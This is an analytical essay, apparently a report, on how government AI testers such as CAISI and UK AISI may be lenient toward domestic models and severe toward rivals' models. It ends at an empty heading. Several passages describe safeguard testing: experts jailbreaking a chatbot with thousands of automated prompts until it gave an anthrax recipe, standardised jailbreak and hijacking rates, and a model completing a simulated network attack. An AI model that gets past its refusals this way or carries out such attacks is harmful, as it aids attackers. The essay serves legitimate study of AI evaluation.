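# Bias in Government AI Testing: Leniency Toward Domestic Models and Severity Toward Rivals' Models

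## Who tests AI models for governments, and what they test

Several governments now test advanced AI models while also wanting domestic AI companies to beat foreign competitors. They test whether a model can help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and how hard it is for a user to get past its refusals. A *state evaluator* is a government body that does this testing, or another body that a government funds or directs to do it. Its reports influence buyers and ministries, and outsiders often cannot repeat the tests.

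The United States is the plainest example of this problem, because one small centre in the Commerce Department tests the models of both American companies and their Chinese competitors. In September 2025 the centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

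Every number in that evaluation may be right, but the department that took the measurements also has the job of promoting American business and would have welcomed the same result even if it were wrong. A tester in that position has a motive for two errors, though the motive doesn't prove that it has made either. *Domestic leniency* means reporting a lower risk for a home-country model than the same evidence would yield for a foreign one. *Foreign severity* means reporting a higher risk for a rival country's model than the same evidence would yield for a domestic one.

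### The testing bodies

The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By late October 2026, when FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) appeared, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists evaluating both "U.S. and adversary" systems among the centre's tasks. The same office is also industry's main point of contact in government and is supposed to guard American technologies against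 "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

The US center, CAISI, has a small budget. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts it at $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) puts it at about $15 million for the year, because it includes half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer also estimates that the British institute has more than three times as many staff, which suggests that CAISI has a few dozen.

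The centre tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. No law requires a developer to submit a model, and nobody in government or industry has to act on the centre's findings. NIST announced the first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. They covered access to major models before and after public release. In May 2026, the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated the first two, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August, but a month later CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that it had still not released the text. The centre's parent department, Commerce, does have the power to block models. It used export controls to block two Anthropic models in 2026, though the centre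 played only a minor part, according to Transformer.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is larger than the American centre. It developed within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the government merged with the business and trade department in July 2026, as Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported. DSIT (2025) budgeted £66 million for the institute in 2025/26, then £60 million a year until 2029/30. Published comparisons put its funding at between "almost six times" and eight times the American centre's. They seem to differ on whether to count the loan. At about $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is nearly six times $15 million, and £60 million is eight times $10 million. The institute has more than 100 technical staff and, according to DSIT, has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

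Britain's institute cannot compel developers to cooperate either. It relies on their goodwill, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The government's position is unclear. In October 2026 it proposed a clause in a cyber security bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that in December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests because Britain might lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone.

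Accounts also differ on how much access the institute has. AISI advertises "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, whereas The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that its researchers get no information about how the top models are trained. Since most frontier development happens in the United States and China, the institute has fewer domestic products to protect than CAISI, but it could lose its access to American companies' models.

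In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a research centre led by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had begun to build a safety benchmark for generative AI. The benchmark is meant to cover 31 risks and score models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. These criteria concern a model's effects on its users more than whether it could help someone attack a power grid. The benchmark's stated purpose is to support industry compliance, and the centre invited companies to help build it, possibly including some whose models it will score. Chen gives no budget or staff figure for the centre and does not say whether developers will have to submit their models.

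### What a test consists of

A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do. For example, PortBench, a test that CAISI built and keeps private, requires the model to rewrite a working command-line program in a different programming language. CAISI then runs the new version on test cases the model has never seen, and the score is the share it passes.

A *safeguard evaluation* measures how well a model or service refuses harmful requests and resists manipulation. In one that The New York Times watched, four experts at the British institute asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. It refused, and they then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave a full recipe. A prompt that gets past a refusal is a *jailbreak*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a more standardised version. CAISI gives each model 30 plainly malicious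 hacking requests, first unmodified and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks works best on that model. It also checks how much relevant detail the answers contain, since a jailbroken model may comply without providing anything useful.

Weak safeguards are bad for everyone except attackers, but a high capability score appeals to a buyer and worries a security ministry. A tester that wanted to discredit a rival's model could therefore be tempted either to understate or to overstate its capabilities.

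Both kinds of evaluation usually rely on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. Outsiders can repeat measurements made with public benchmarks, but the tasks may be in a model's training data, in which case the score partly reflects memorization. Private benchmarks such as PortBench avoid this problem, but outsiders have to trust the tester.

CAISI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model using item response theory, a method also used to score school exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)). When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. On CAISI's published scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, so a model that solved half the tasks at some difficulty would solve ten in eleven with 400 more points. CAISI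 estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the table of results, then finds the American model whose ability matches that of the Chinese model being tested. The *capability lag* is the time between the two models' releases. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months. The lag depends on which tasks are in the table, and CAISI chooses them.

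The tester also decides how much effort to put into *elicitation*, which means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools and computing budget. A low score can therefore reflect a weak model or too little elicitation. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics problems with a prompt that Z.ai supplies, and without that prompt the scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent. For PortBench, it set a budget of one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), weighted so that the model's own output counts most. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software repairs, tend to be lower than other testers' scores, probably because of differences in prompts, budget and the software around the model. In its evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) held budgets and surrounding software constant across models. This helps guard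 against favouritism, although the same set-up may still suit one model better than another.

### Hosted services, open weights and consent

Most people use a model like GPT-5.5 as a *hosted service*, sending prompts to computers that the developer or a cloud partner controls and getting answers back. This lets the developer add defences around the model, such as a separate program (a classifier) that screens conversations for dangerous biology. CAISI calls these defences system-level safeguards and the model's own refusals model-level safeguards. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, the numbers set during training, anyone can download and run. The download does not include the developer's system-level safeguards, and a skilled user can also remove the model's own refusals.

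The leading American models are closed and the leading Chinese ones are mostly open-weight, so testers get access to them in different ways. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers without needing anything from Z.ai. It reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, and for the capability tests it used versions with the system-level safeguards switched off, which the public cannot get. Any tester can buy access to a released closed model, but early access or a version without safeguards requires the developer's agreement. A developer that dislikes a report can refuse next time, which gives OpenAI and Anthropic leverage that Z.ai lacks.

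This arrangement has mixed effects for the American models. In capability tests they run without their safeguards and show their full strength, which makes them look both more able and more dangerous. In safeguard tests they kept every defence that the public version has, while GLM-5.2 ran with no system-level safeguards added, which makes the American models look safer by comparison. CAISI's reason is that this matches how people would deploy each model. That is true for a company that runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but not for customers of Z.ai's hosted service, which CAISI did not test. CAISI warned that results there might differ, especially on security and safeguards.

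Testers also lose this easy access when a Chinese model cannot yet be downloaded. In July 2026, the British and American testers jointly examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due to be released. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of cyber tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks and had a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models.

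Anyone can test a model once its weights are public. CAISI published an assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on 17 September 2026. Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, published its own twelve days later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Japan's AI safety institute followed on 30 October, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Far fewer outsiders can test a closed model. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, The New York Times reports. Outside testers therefore have a fair chance of catching an error about GLM-5.3, but a much smaller chance of catching one about Mythos.

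### Who relies on the results

Government buyers use the test results directly. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI helps the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, evaluate AI at the point of procurement. If CAISI were too lenient toward American models, the agency could buy a system that attackers can turn against it. If CAISI were too harsh on foreign models, the agency could pay more than it needs to, since CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Competitors also use the results. Anthropic's post on GLM-5.3 cites CAISI's assessment of that model, and an overly harsh verdict on one developer's model helps other developers promote their own.

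For security ministries, the main danger of a wrong test result is bad timing. Hospitals and utilities start to strengthen their defences too late if a tester understates what a domestic model can do, and staff and money go to the wrong threat if it overstates what a foreign model can do. Legislators' decisions last longer, because a statute is harder to reverse than a purchase. Members of Congress have drafted bills on the centre's funding and on licensing private auditors of AI models, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why some of the centre's reports had stopped appearing. A lenient finding on a domestic model could persuade legislators that domestic developers need no binding rules, and a severe finding on a foreign model could win votes for a ban that the evidence does not support.

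Foreign governments are probably the most exposed to biased testing. Reuters reported in *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) that, after the British institute tested Mythos, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from its work. A country without a large testing body can rerun some of the tests on a Chinese open-weight model, but for an unreleased American model it has to trust the developer, the US government or the British government.

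## What makes a safety finding biased

Domestic leniency and foreign severity are both forms of bias in which a tester reports two models with the same abilities and weaknesses differently because of where they come from. A tester can do this without lying or even noticing. The report can be biased even if every number is correct, because an accurate score can mislead when presented with a badly chosen comparison.

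Reports can also differ for innocent reasons, most simply by chance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, tried different prompts and settings when testing OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Average scores ranged from 74 to 80 per cent, but with so few questions the differences were not statistically significant. Averaging many runs reduces random errors, because they help a model about as often as they hurt it, but it doesn't reduce bias, which pushes every run in the same direction.

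Two models may also get different reports because the models themselves differ. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 graded about 450 transcripts of AI behaviour on a five-point scale and gave Claude models 0.34 points more than other companies' models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro graded the same transcripts and gave the Claude models leads of 0.39 and 0.35 points. Since these competing graders gave Claude models at least as large a lead, the most likely explanation is that the Claude models behaved better, rather than that Claude Opus 4.5 favoured its own family.

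It is harder to tell bias from a justified difference in concern. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department barred the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* explains that the department considered the risk unacceptable however well the product worked, because Russian law compels companies to cooperate with the intelligence services and antivirus software has privileged access to its users' systems. Kaspersky's origin affected the verdict through a stated fact about the law, which would count equally against any other company in the same position.

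The same argument applies to a Chinese chatbot that sends its users' prompts to servers in China, but not to a copy of the same model downloaded and run on an American company's own computers, because that copy sends no data to China. Writers who otherwise disagree accept this distinction. The Just Security article favors restrictions on Chinese models, while *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (Hartford, 2025) calls NIST's 2025 report on DeepSeek a "hit piece" and accuses the agency of deliberately blurring the two situations.

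A downloaded model may still have faults that come from its origin, but a tester can measure them. Just Security cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Reporting such a result is not bias, but it would be bias to let worries about Chinese law affect an unrelated score, such as how well the model solves programming tasks.

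### How one belief can lead to two verdicts

A tester can read the evidence honestly and still treat two models differently, because evidence about danger is rarely conclusive and somebody has to decide when it is strong enough for a warning. Suppose that a tester believes with probability *p* that a model is dangerous. Let *F* be the cost to the tester of a false alarm, and *M* the cost to the tester of missing a real danger. If the tester sounds the alarm, it will be wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it stays silent, the expected cost is *pM*. The alarm is the cheaper choice when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pM*, which is the same as

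*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Doctors use the same rule to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* credits the classic version to Pauker and Kassirer. In an example from *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, an unnecessary intervention has a harm of 5 and catching a real cancer has a benefit of 80, so the doctor should intervene when the probability of cancer is above 5/(5 + 80), or about 6 per cent. Such a low threshold is reasonable because the patient bears most of the harm from either mistake, and a missed cancer is far worse for them than an unneeded procedure.

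A state evaluator may instead be weighing the consequences for itself, which can depend on whose model it is testing. A false alarm about a domestic model might anger a company whose cooperation the evaluator needs, while a false alarm about a rival's model might do the evaluator almost no harm. The numbers below are invented to show the effect.

| | Domestic model | Foreign model |
|---|---|---|
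| Cost of a false alarm (*F*) | 8 | 1 |
| Cost of a missed danger (*M*) | 2 | 9 |
| Alarm threshold, *F*/(*F* + *M*) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Expected cost of an alarm at *p* = 0.4 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Expected cost of silence at *p* = 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Verdict at *p* = 0.4 | No alarm | Alarm |

The tester in this example has the same evidence about both models and believes each has a 40 per cent chance of being dangerous, but it warns the public about the foreign model and clears the domestic one. The verdicts differ for any probability *p* between 0.1 and 0.8. Outside that range they agree, so even a tester with badly skewed incentives would condemn an obviously dangerous domestic model and pass an obviously harmless foreign one. Detecting the bias would therefore require looking at borderline cases.

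More testing would help if it moved *p* out of the disputed range, but that may take a lot of prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change a tester's mind. Suppose a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, and an acceptable model does so for one in 2,000. If a tester sends 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public benchmark, and gets no harmful answers, the odds that the model is dangerous fall only to 0.77 times what they were. In the example above, *p* would drop from 0.4 to about 0.34, and the verdicts would still be opposite. Getting *p* below the foreign model's threshold of 0.1 would take about 3,600 prompts with no harmful answers.

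A tester can use different thresholds without bias if they reflect the possible harm to the public. A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but nobody can recall an open-weight one once people have downloaded it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AISI, makes this point. A missed danger therefore does more lasting harm in an open-weight model, and a tester could reasonably set a lower threshold for one. For this to be fair, the tester would have to use the same threshold for American open-weight models.

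### Where bias can enter a test

Testers apply the alarm threshold at the end of a test, but they make many choices before then, and each can change the evidence. The table gives examples of choices that would make a domestic model look safer or a rival's model look more dangerous.

| Stage | To make a domestic model look safer | To make a rival's model look more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Skip the most capable version | Pick the version with the weakest defences |
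| Questions | Ask for openly malicious help, which the model refuses | Ask for the same help disguised as routine work |
| Benchmarks | Leave out the dangerous tasks it does best | Use mainly the dangerous tasks it does best |
| Elicitation | Stop before dangerous abilities appear | Keep trying until one appears |
| Comparison models | Compare it with something worse | Compare it with the best-defended model available |
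| Safeguards | Leave every defence on | Switch the defences off |
| Pass mark | Count only repeated success as dangerous | Count a single success as dangerous |
| Summary | Begin with what the model refused | Begin with what it agreed to do |

Most of these choices can be reasonable, as when CAISI tested the capabilities of American models without their system-level safeguards. A choice shows bias only if the tester would have chosen differently had the same model come from another country.

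CAISI's test of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 shows how much the choice of questions matters. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks that required it to build a working attack on a piece of software step by step. CAISI published both results, but a tester could have made the model's safeguards look strong or nonexistent by using only one set of questions. The format of a question may matter too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) predicts that multiple-choice tests will misjudge the risk from what models know about weapons.

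Benchmark choice can change how far behind a model seems to be. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's benchmarks it was about as capable as one released eight months earlier. Within CAISI's set, V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by one to five percentage points on three competition mathematics benchmarks but lost by 16 and 17 points on two benchmarks whose tasks are not public. CAISI fixed its set before it saw the results and gave each of five subject areas equal weight, so it could not pick the benchmarks that made DeepSeek look worst. This precaution wouldn't help if the set had favoured American models from the beginning.

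Elicitation is harder to judge, because even equal treatment can distort the result. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the British institute, tested six American models with far more tokens than testers usually allow. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens increased scores by almost 12 percentage points on average, but the gain varied widely between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, nearly doubling the usual budget added only 0.3 points. Newer models generally did better at large budgets, where they solved problems that older ones could not.

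A tester that gives every model the same small budget may understate what the strongest models can do, and most of those are American. This would make American models look less dangerous than they are and Chinese models look closer to them in capability. The tester is biased if it knows about this effect and keeps the budget small for that reason, but not if it would have set the same budget with the countries reversed. An outsider who saw only the scores could not tell which was the case.

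The software that gives a model its tools and instructions also has a large effect. Epoch AI found that changing only this software moved scores on another set of software repair tasks by up to 11 per cent for GPT-5 and up to 15 per cent for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. This is why *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities that doesn't explain how the tester drew them out is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

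Hosting can also lower an open-weight model's scores. Epoch AI found that some hosting companies cut answers short or returned errors. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 itself, and it checked its set-up by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two public benchmarks. AISI says it probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune its methods for them.

A high failure rate means little without other models to compare it with. Kaur points out that an attack that works nine times in ten on safe and dangerous models alike cannot help a tester tell them apart. A tester that reports such an attack on a Chinese model has to try it on other models, and its choice of those models will affect how bad the Chinese one looks. Hartford complains that CAISI's 2025 report compared DeepSeek with no other open models, such as Meta's Llama or the French company Mistral's models.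 He overstates this, since one of the report's four American models, gpt-oss, is open. But the report's headline figure for hijacking, that DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions, comes from a comparison with "U.S. frontier models". Testing an open-weight model from a third country would have helped show whether the problem was peculiar to DeepSeek or common among open models.

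### Being behind and being dangerous

Saying that a rival's model is behind is different from saying that it is dangerous, and a tester can exaggerate one claim while playing down the other. Howard Lutnick's statement about the 2025 report conflated the two. According to NIST, he said that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" and that this weakness "isn't just technical" but showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

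Only some weaknesses make a model dangerous. A model that is easy to hijack puts the company using it at risk, because an attacker can turn it against that company, but a model that is bad at hacking is less dangerous to everyone else, because it gives criminals less help. Evidence that a rival's model lacks skill is therefore usually evidence that it is safer in the hands of a criminal. Likewise, claiming that domestic models are the most capable implies that they could do the most damage without their safeguards.

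A model can also be well behind the leaders and still be dangerous. UK AISI and CAISI had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got to step 28.5. In a separate test of 41 tasks, it never ran its own code on the target, which is the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models did so on about 20. Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small and weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it a way in, and its safeguards did nothing to stop it.

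The choice of pass mark and the order of the summary affect which of these facts a reader remembers. Kimi K3 counts as dangerous if one success is enough, but not if it has to succeed in most of its attempts. The testers begin their list of main findings by stating that Kimi K3 performs "significantly below" the leading models, and they mention the completed attack much further down the page. Testers who wanted to alarm readers could have reversed that order without changing any of the numbers.

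Exaggerating a rival's lag can understate the danger. AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, because it is roughly how long defenders have before a dangerous ability becomes available without safeguards. It found that two recent Chinese models were four to seven months behind in hacking ability, while earlier open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. If the true gap is four months and a government reports eight, its domestic AI companies look further ahead, but its hospitals and power companies think they have twice as long to prepare as they do. This would be unfair to the rival's engineers, but it would not be foreign severity, because the tester would have reported too low a risk.

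### What evidence could show bias

A *blind retest* matches the definition of bias most closely, because it changes only the model's apparent origin. Testers could give the same transcripts to two groups of graders, telling one group that the model is American and the other that it is Chinese. If the second group gave worse marks, the label would have to be the cause. Blinding is harder when testers talk to a model directly, since it may name its maker or reveal its origin in its answer to a question about Tiananmen Square. A blind retest also cannot detect bias in the choice of benchmarks or models, because those choices come before the grading.

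*Matched models* can help check those earlier choices for bias. An outsider could pair American and Chinese models that have similar abilities and the same kind of release, then check whether the tester asked the same questions about both and used the same pass mark. But few leading models can be paired well, because the American and Chinese ones are mostly released in different ways. Smaller or older models would be easier to match.

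*Independent replication* means that someone else repeats the measurement. Epoch AI has done this for the GPQA scores that AI developers report for their own models, checking whether each score differs from Epoch's by more than chance would explain. Epoch's scores have a standard error of 2 to 3 percentage points, so the method flags a reported score only if it is off by about 4 to 6 points or more. The same method would work on a government's scores, but it would miss a smaller bias on any one model. If a tester scored every Chinese model 3 points too low and every American model accurately, the pattern would show up only after many replications.

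*Comparison across testers* uses the same reasoning as the study of Claude's grades. A large gap between American and Chinese models in an American report proves little, but a gap much larger than other testers found would be suspicious. The American tester, CAISI, and the British tester, AISI, roughly agree on GLM-5.2. CAISI found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, and AISI found the same on short tasks. On longer simulated attacks, AISI put it level with an older model, Opus 4.5, so the British result was if anything less flattering to the Chinese model. This is some evidence that CAISI did not understate GLM-5.2's hacking ability. The evidence would be stronger from a country with no stake in the contest, since Britain is an American ally and the two institutes work together.

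A harsh result cannot show bias without such a check, because a fair tester would also judge a bad model harshly. CAISI's 2025 report found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Either a rigged comparison or weak safeguards in DeepSeek's model could produce that gap. Hartford himself accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak, and if he is right, CAISI found a real difference. He thinks the company spent less on safety training.

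Hartford has an interest of his own because he makes uncensored models, but this doesn't make him wrong, just as the Commerce Department's interest doesn't make CAISI wrong. His criticism is weaker because he doesn't retest the disputed figures. He invites readers to run DeepSeek's model at home and watch their network traffic, which would show whether it sends data to China but not whether it is unusually easy to jailbreak. His claim that gpt-oss is "hilariously easy to jailbreak" would be worth testing. If the jailbreak that CAISI used on DeepSeek worked equally well on gpt-oss, and CAISI had reported only the DeepSeek result as a danger, he would have evidence of bias.

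## Why a government tester may go easy on domestic developers

A tester can have reason to be lenient toward domestic developers without anyone being corrupt. The argument has four premises:

1. The government wants the domestic developer to succeed.
2. The government controls the tester's money and leadership.
3. The tester can foresee which findings would be unwelcome.
4. The tester's work leaves enough room for judgment that it can avoid those findings without falsifying anything.

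If all four hold, a tester that cares about its budget and its staff's careers has a reason to report less risk than it finds. It may also have reasons to be strict, and these could be stronger.

### How well the premises fit the American tester

The first premise is true of the American AI industry as a whole. The Commerce Department's mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities" (quoted in Transformer), and it both promotes and controls American exports. When Howard Lutnick announced CAISI's new role in June 2025, he made the tester part of this work. He complained that national security had been used as a cover for regulation, promised that innovators would no longer face such limits, and said that CAISI would both evaluate and enhance American innovation. NIST (2025) summarizes CAISI's task as "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial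 AI systems". Publishing a serious finding against an American model therefore conflicts with CAISI's job of promoting the American industry.

This conflict existed before the AI Safety Institute was renamed. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, points out that the earlier institute was also part of the Commerce Department and struggled to give academics and civil society groups a real say, although it was supposed to work with them as well as with companies.

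The administration has more control over the centre's leadership than over its money. Congress sets the basic budget, so a minister who dislikes a report can't simply cancel the centre's funding. But the administration chooses who runs the centre, and in April 2026 it removed a new director after four days. Around the same time, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who directs White House science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to work under Kratsios and Cairncross. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's staff were informally answering to a White House office.

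A tester could easily foresee which findings would be unwelcome in 2025, when Lutnick had just said what he wanted. This became harder in 2026. The president's advisers disagreed with one another, so a tester that wanted to please the White House that summer would have had to guess which side would win. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, warned that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". Other officials were holding back American models at the time.

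NIST's written instructions direct the centre to look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' systems, but include no matching item for American systems. Staff who follow them could miss a hidden flaw in an American model without intending to be lenient. The gap may be smaller in practice, since NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page from December 2025, describes research on jailbreaks and backdoor detection without limiting it to foreign models.

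The fourth premise is the safest to assume, because a tester's choice of benchmarks, elicitation method or alarm threshold can decide the result in a borderline case. Testers also lack an agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google started working on one only after a dispute in June 2026 over whether a jailbreak of an Anthropic model was trivial or a threat to national security.

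### What a company gains from silence

*Regulatory capture* is the process by which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole published an influential mathematical model of it in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In the model, a company knows whether its costs are low or high, but the legislature doesn't. A low-cost company makes extra profit as a result, because the legislature has to offer terms that a high-cost company could accept. The agency overseeing the company sometimes discovers the true costs. It can then prove what it found or pretend to have found nothing, but it can't forge evidence.

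Let *R* be the extra profit that a low-cost company keeps if the agency stays silent. The company would share some of it with the agency, but open bribes are illegal, so it has to use roundabout rewards such as future jobs. These are wasteful, and giving the agency a benefit worth 1 costs the company 1 + λ. The most that it can offer is therefore

*R* / (1 + λ).

The agency reports truthfully if the legislature pays it at least this much for each damaging finding. If the agency's silence is worth $10 million to the company and λ is 1, the legislature has to pay $5 million. In the model, the legislature can also reduce *R* by reimbursing more of the company's actual costs. This leaves the company less profit to protect, but also gives it less reason to save money.

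This model can be applied to AI testing by replacing low costs with a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard. Its assumption that the agency can hide evidence but not forge it fits fairly well. A tester can leave a jailbreak out of its report, but it would struggle to invent one, because the developer would ask to see it. The model therefore explains leniency toward companies that can reward the tester better than it explains exaggeration about companies that can't.

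A bad report could cost a developer's owners a lot of money, while CAISI is paid nothing extra for finding a dangerous flaw. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). If a bad report reduced that by only 0.01%, the owners would lose about $97 million, more than six times CAISI's annual budget.

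Laffont and Tirole's model fits less well for the officials CAISI answers to. In the model, the legislature wants to know the truth and would pay for it. CAISI answers to a cabinet secretary who may prefer not to hear bad news about American AI models, and in that case the company doesn't have to offer the tester anything for leniency. Moving the tester further from the industry would not solve this problem, because the pressure would come from the government itself.

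### Access, political support and jobs

Companies can legally reward or punish a tester, most simply by granting or refusing access to their models. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of unreleased models. A tester that expects to examine a company's next five models has more to lose from a harsh report than one that will never need the company again. Testers may be growing more dependent on companies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated.

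But developers also need the tester, because some risks are hard for anyone but a government to measure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gives the example of whether a model knows classified information and might leak it (Gold, *'It feels like early COVID'*, CNN). A developer that stopped cooperating would lose this help and might look as if it had something to hide. No developer is publicly known to have cut off the American or British tester over a harsh finding, though this could be because the testers softened their reports in advance.

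Companies can also give a tester political support. In early 2025 Elon Musk led DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, which threatened the future of what was then the US AI Safety Institute. Most of the institute's staff were still on probation and so were easy to dismiss. Musk's own company, xAI, had signed an agreement to work with the institute, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025). The institute therefore had a testing partner whose owner could help to close it. Axios attributes the institute's survival partly to support from the technology industry, so the institute also had reason to be grateful to the companies whose models it tested. There is no evidence that fear of Musk or gratitude to the industry changed a test result.

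Staff also move between testers and developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, later joined Anthropic, and Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI before becoming the institute's head of AI safety. Someone who hopes to work for a developer may avoid offending it, but may also want to impress it by finding problems that others missed. Studies of other American agencies have found both patterns. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan et al., 2015) found that lawyers at the US securities regulator generally enforced the law more aggressively if they later joined law firms that defended the accused.

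In CAISI's case, links to a developer may have done that developer more harm than good. Goldman suggests that Anthropic's hiring of Kelly and other former Biden officials contributed to the hostility between the company and Trump's advisers. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, who had come from Anthropic. Transformer reports that it did so partly out of antipathy toward the company.

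### Reasons to be strict

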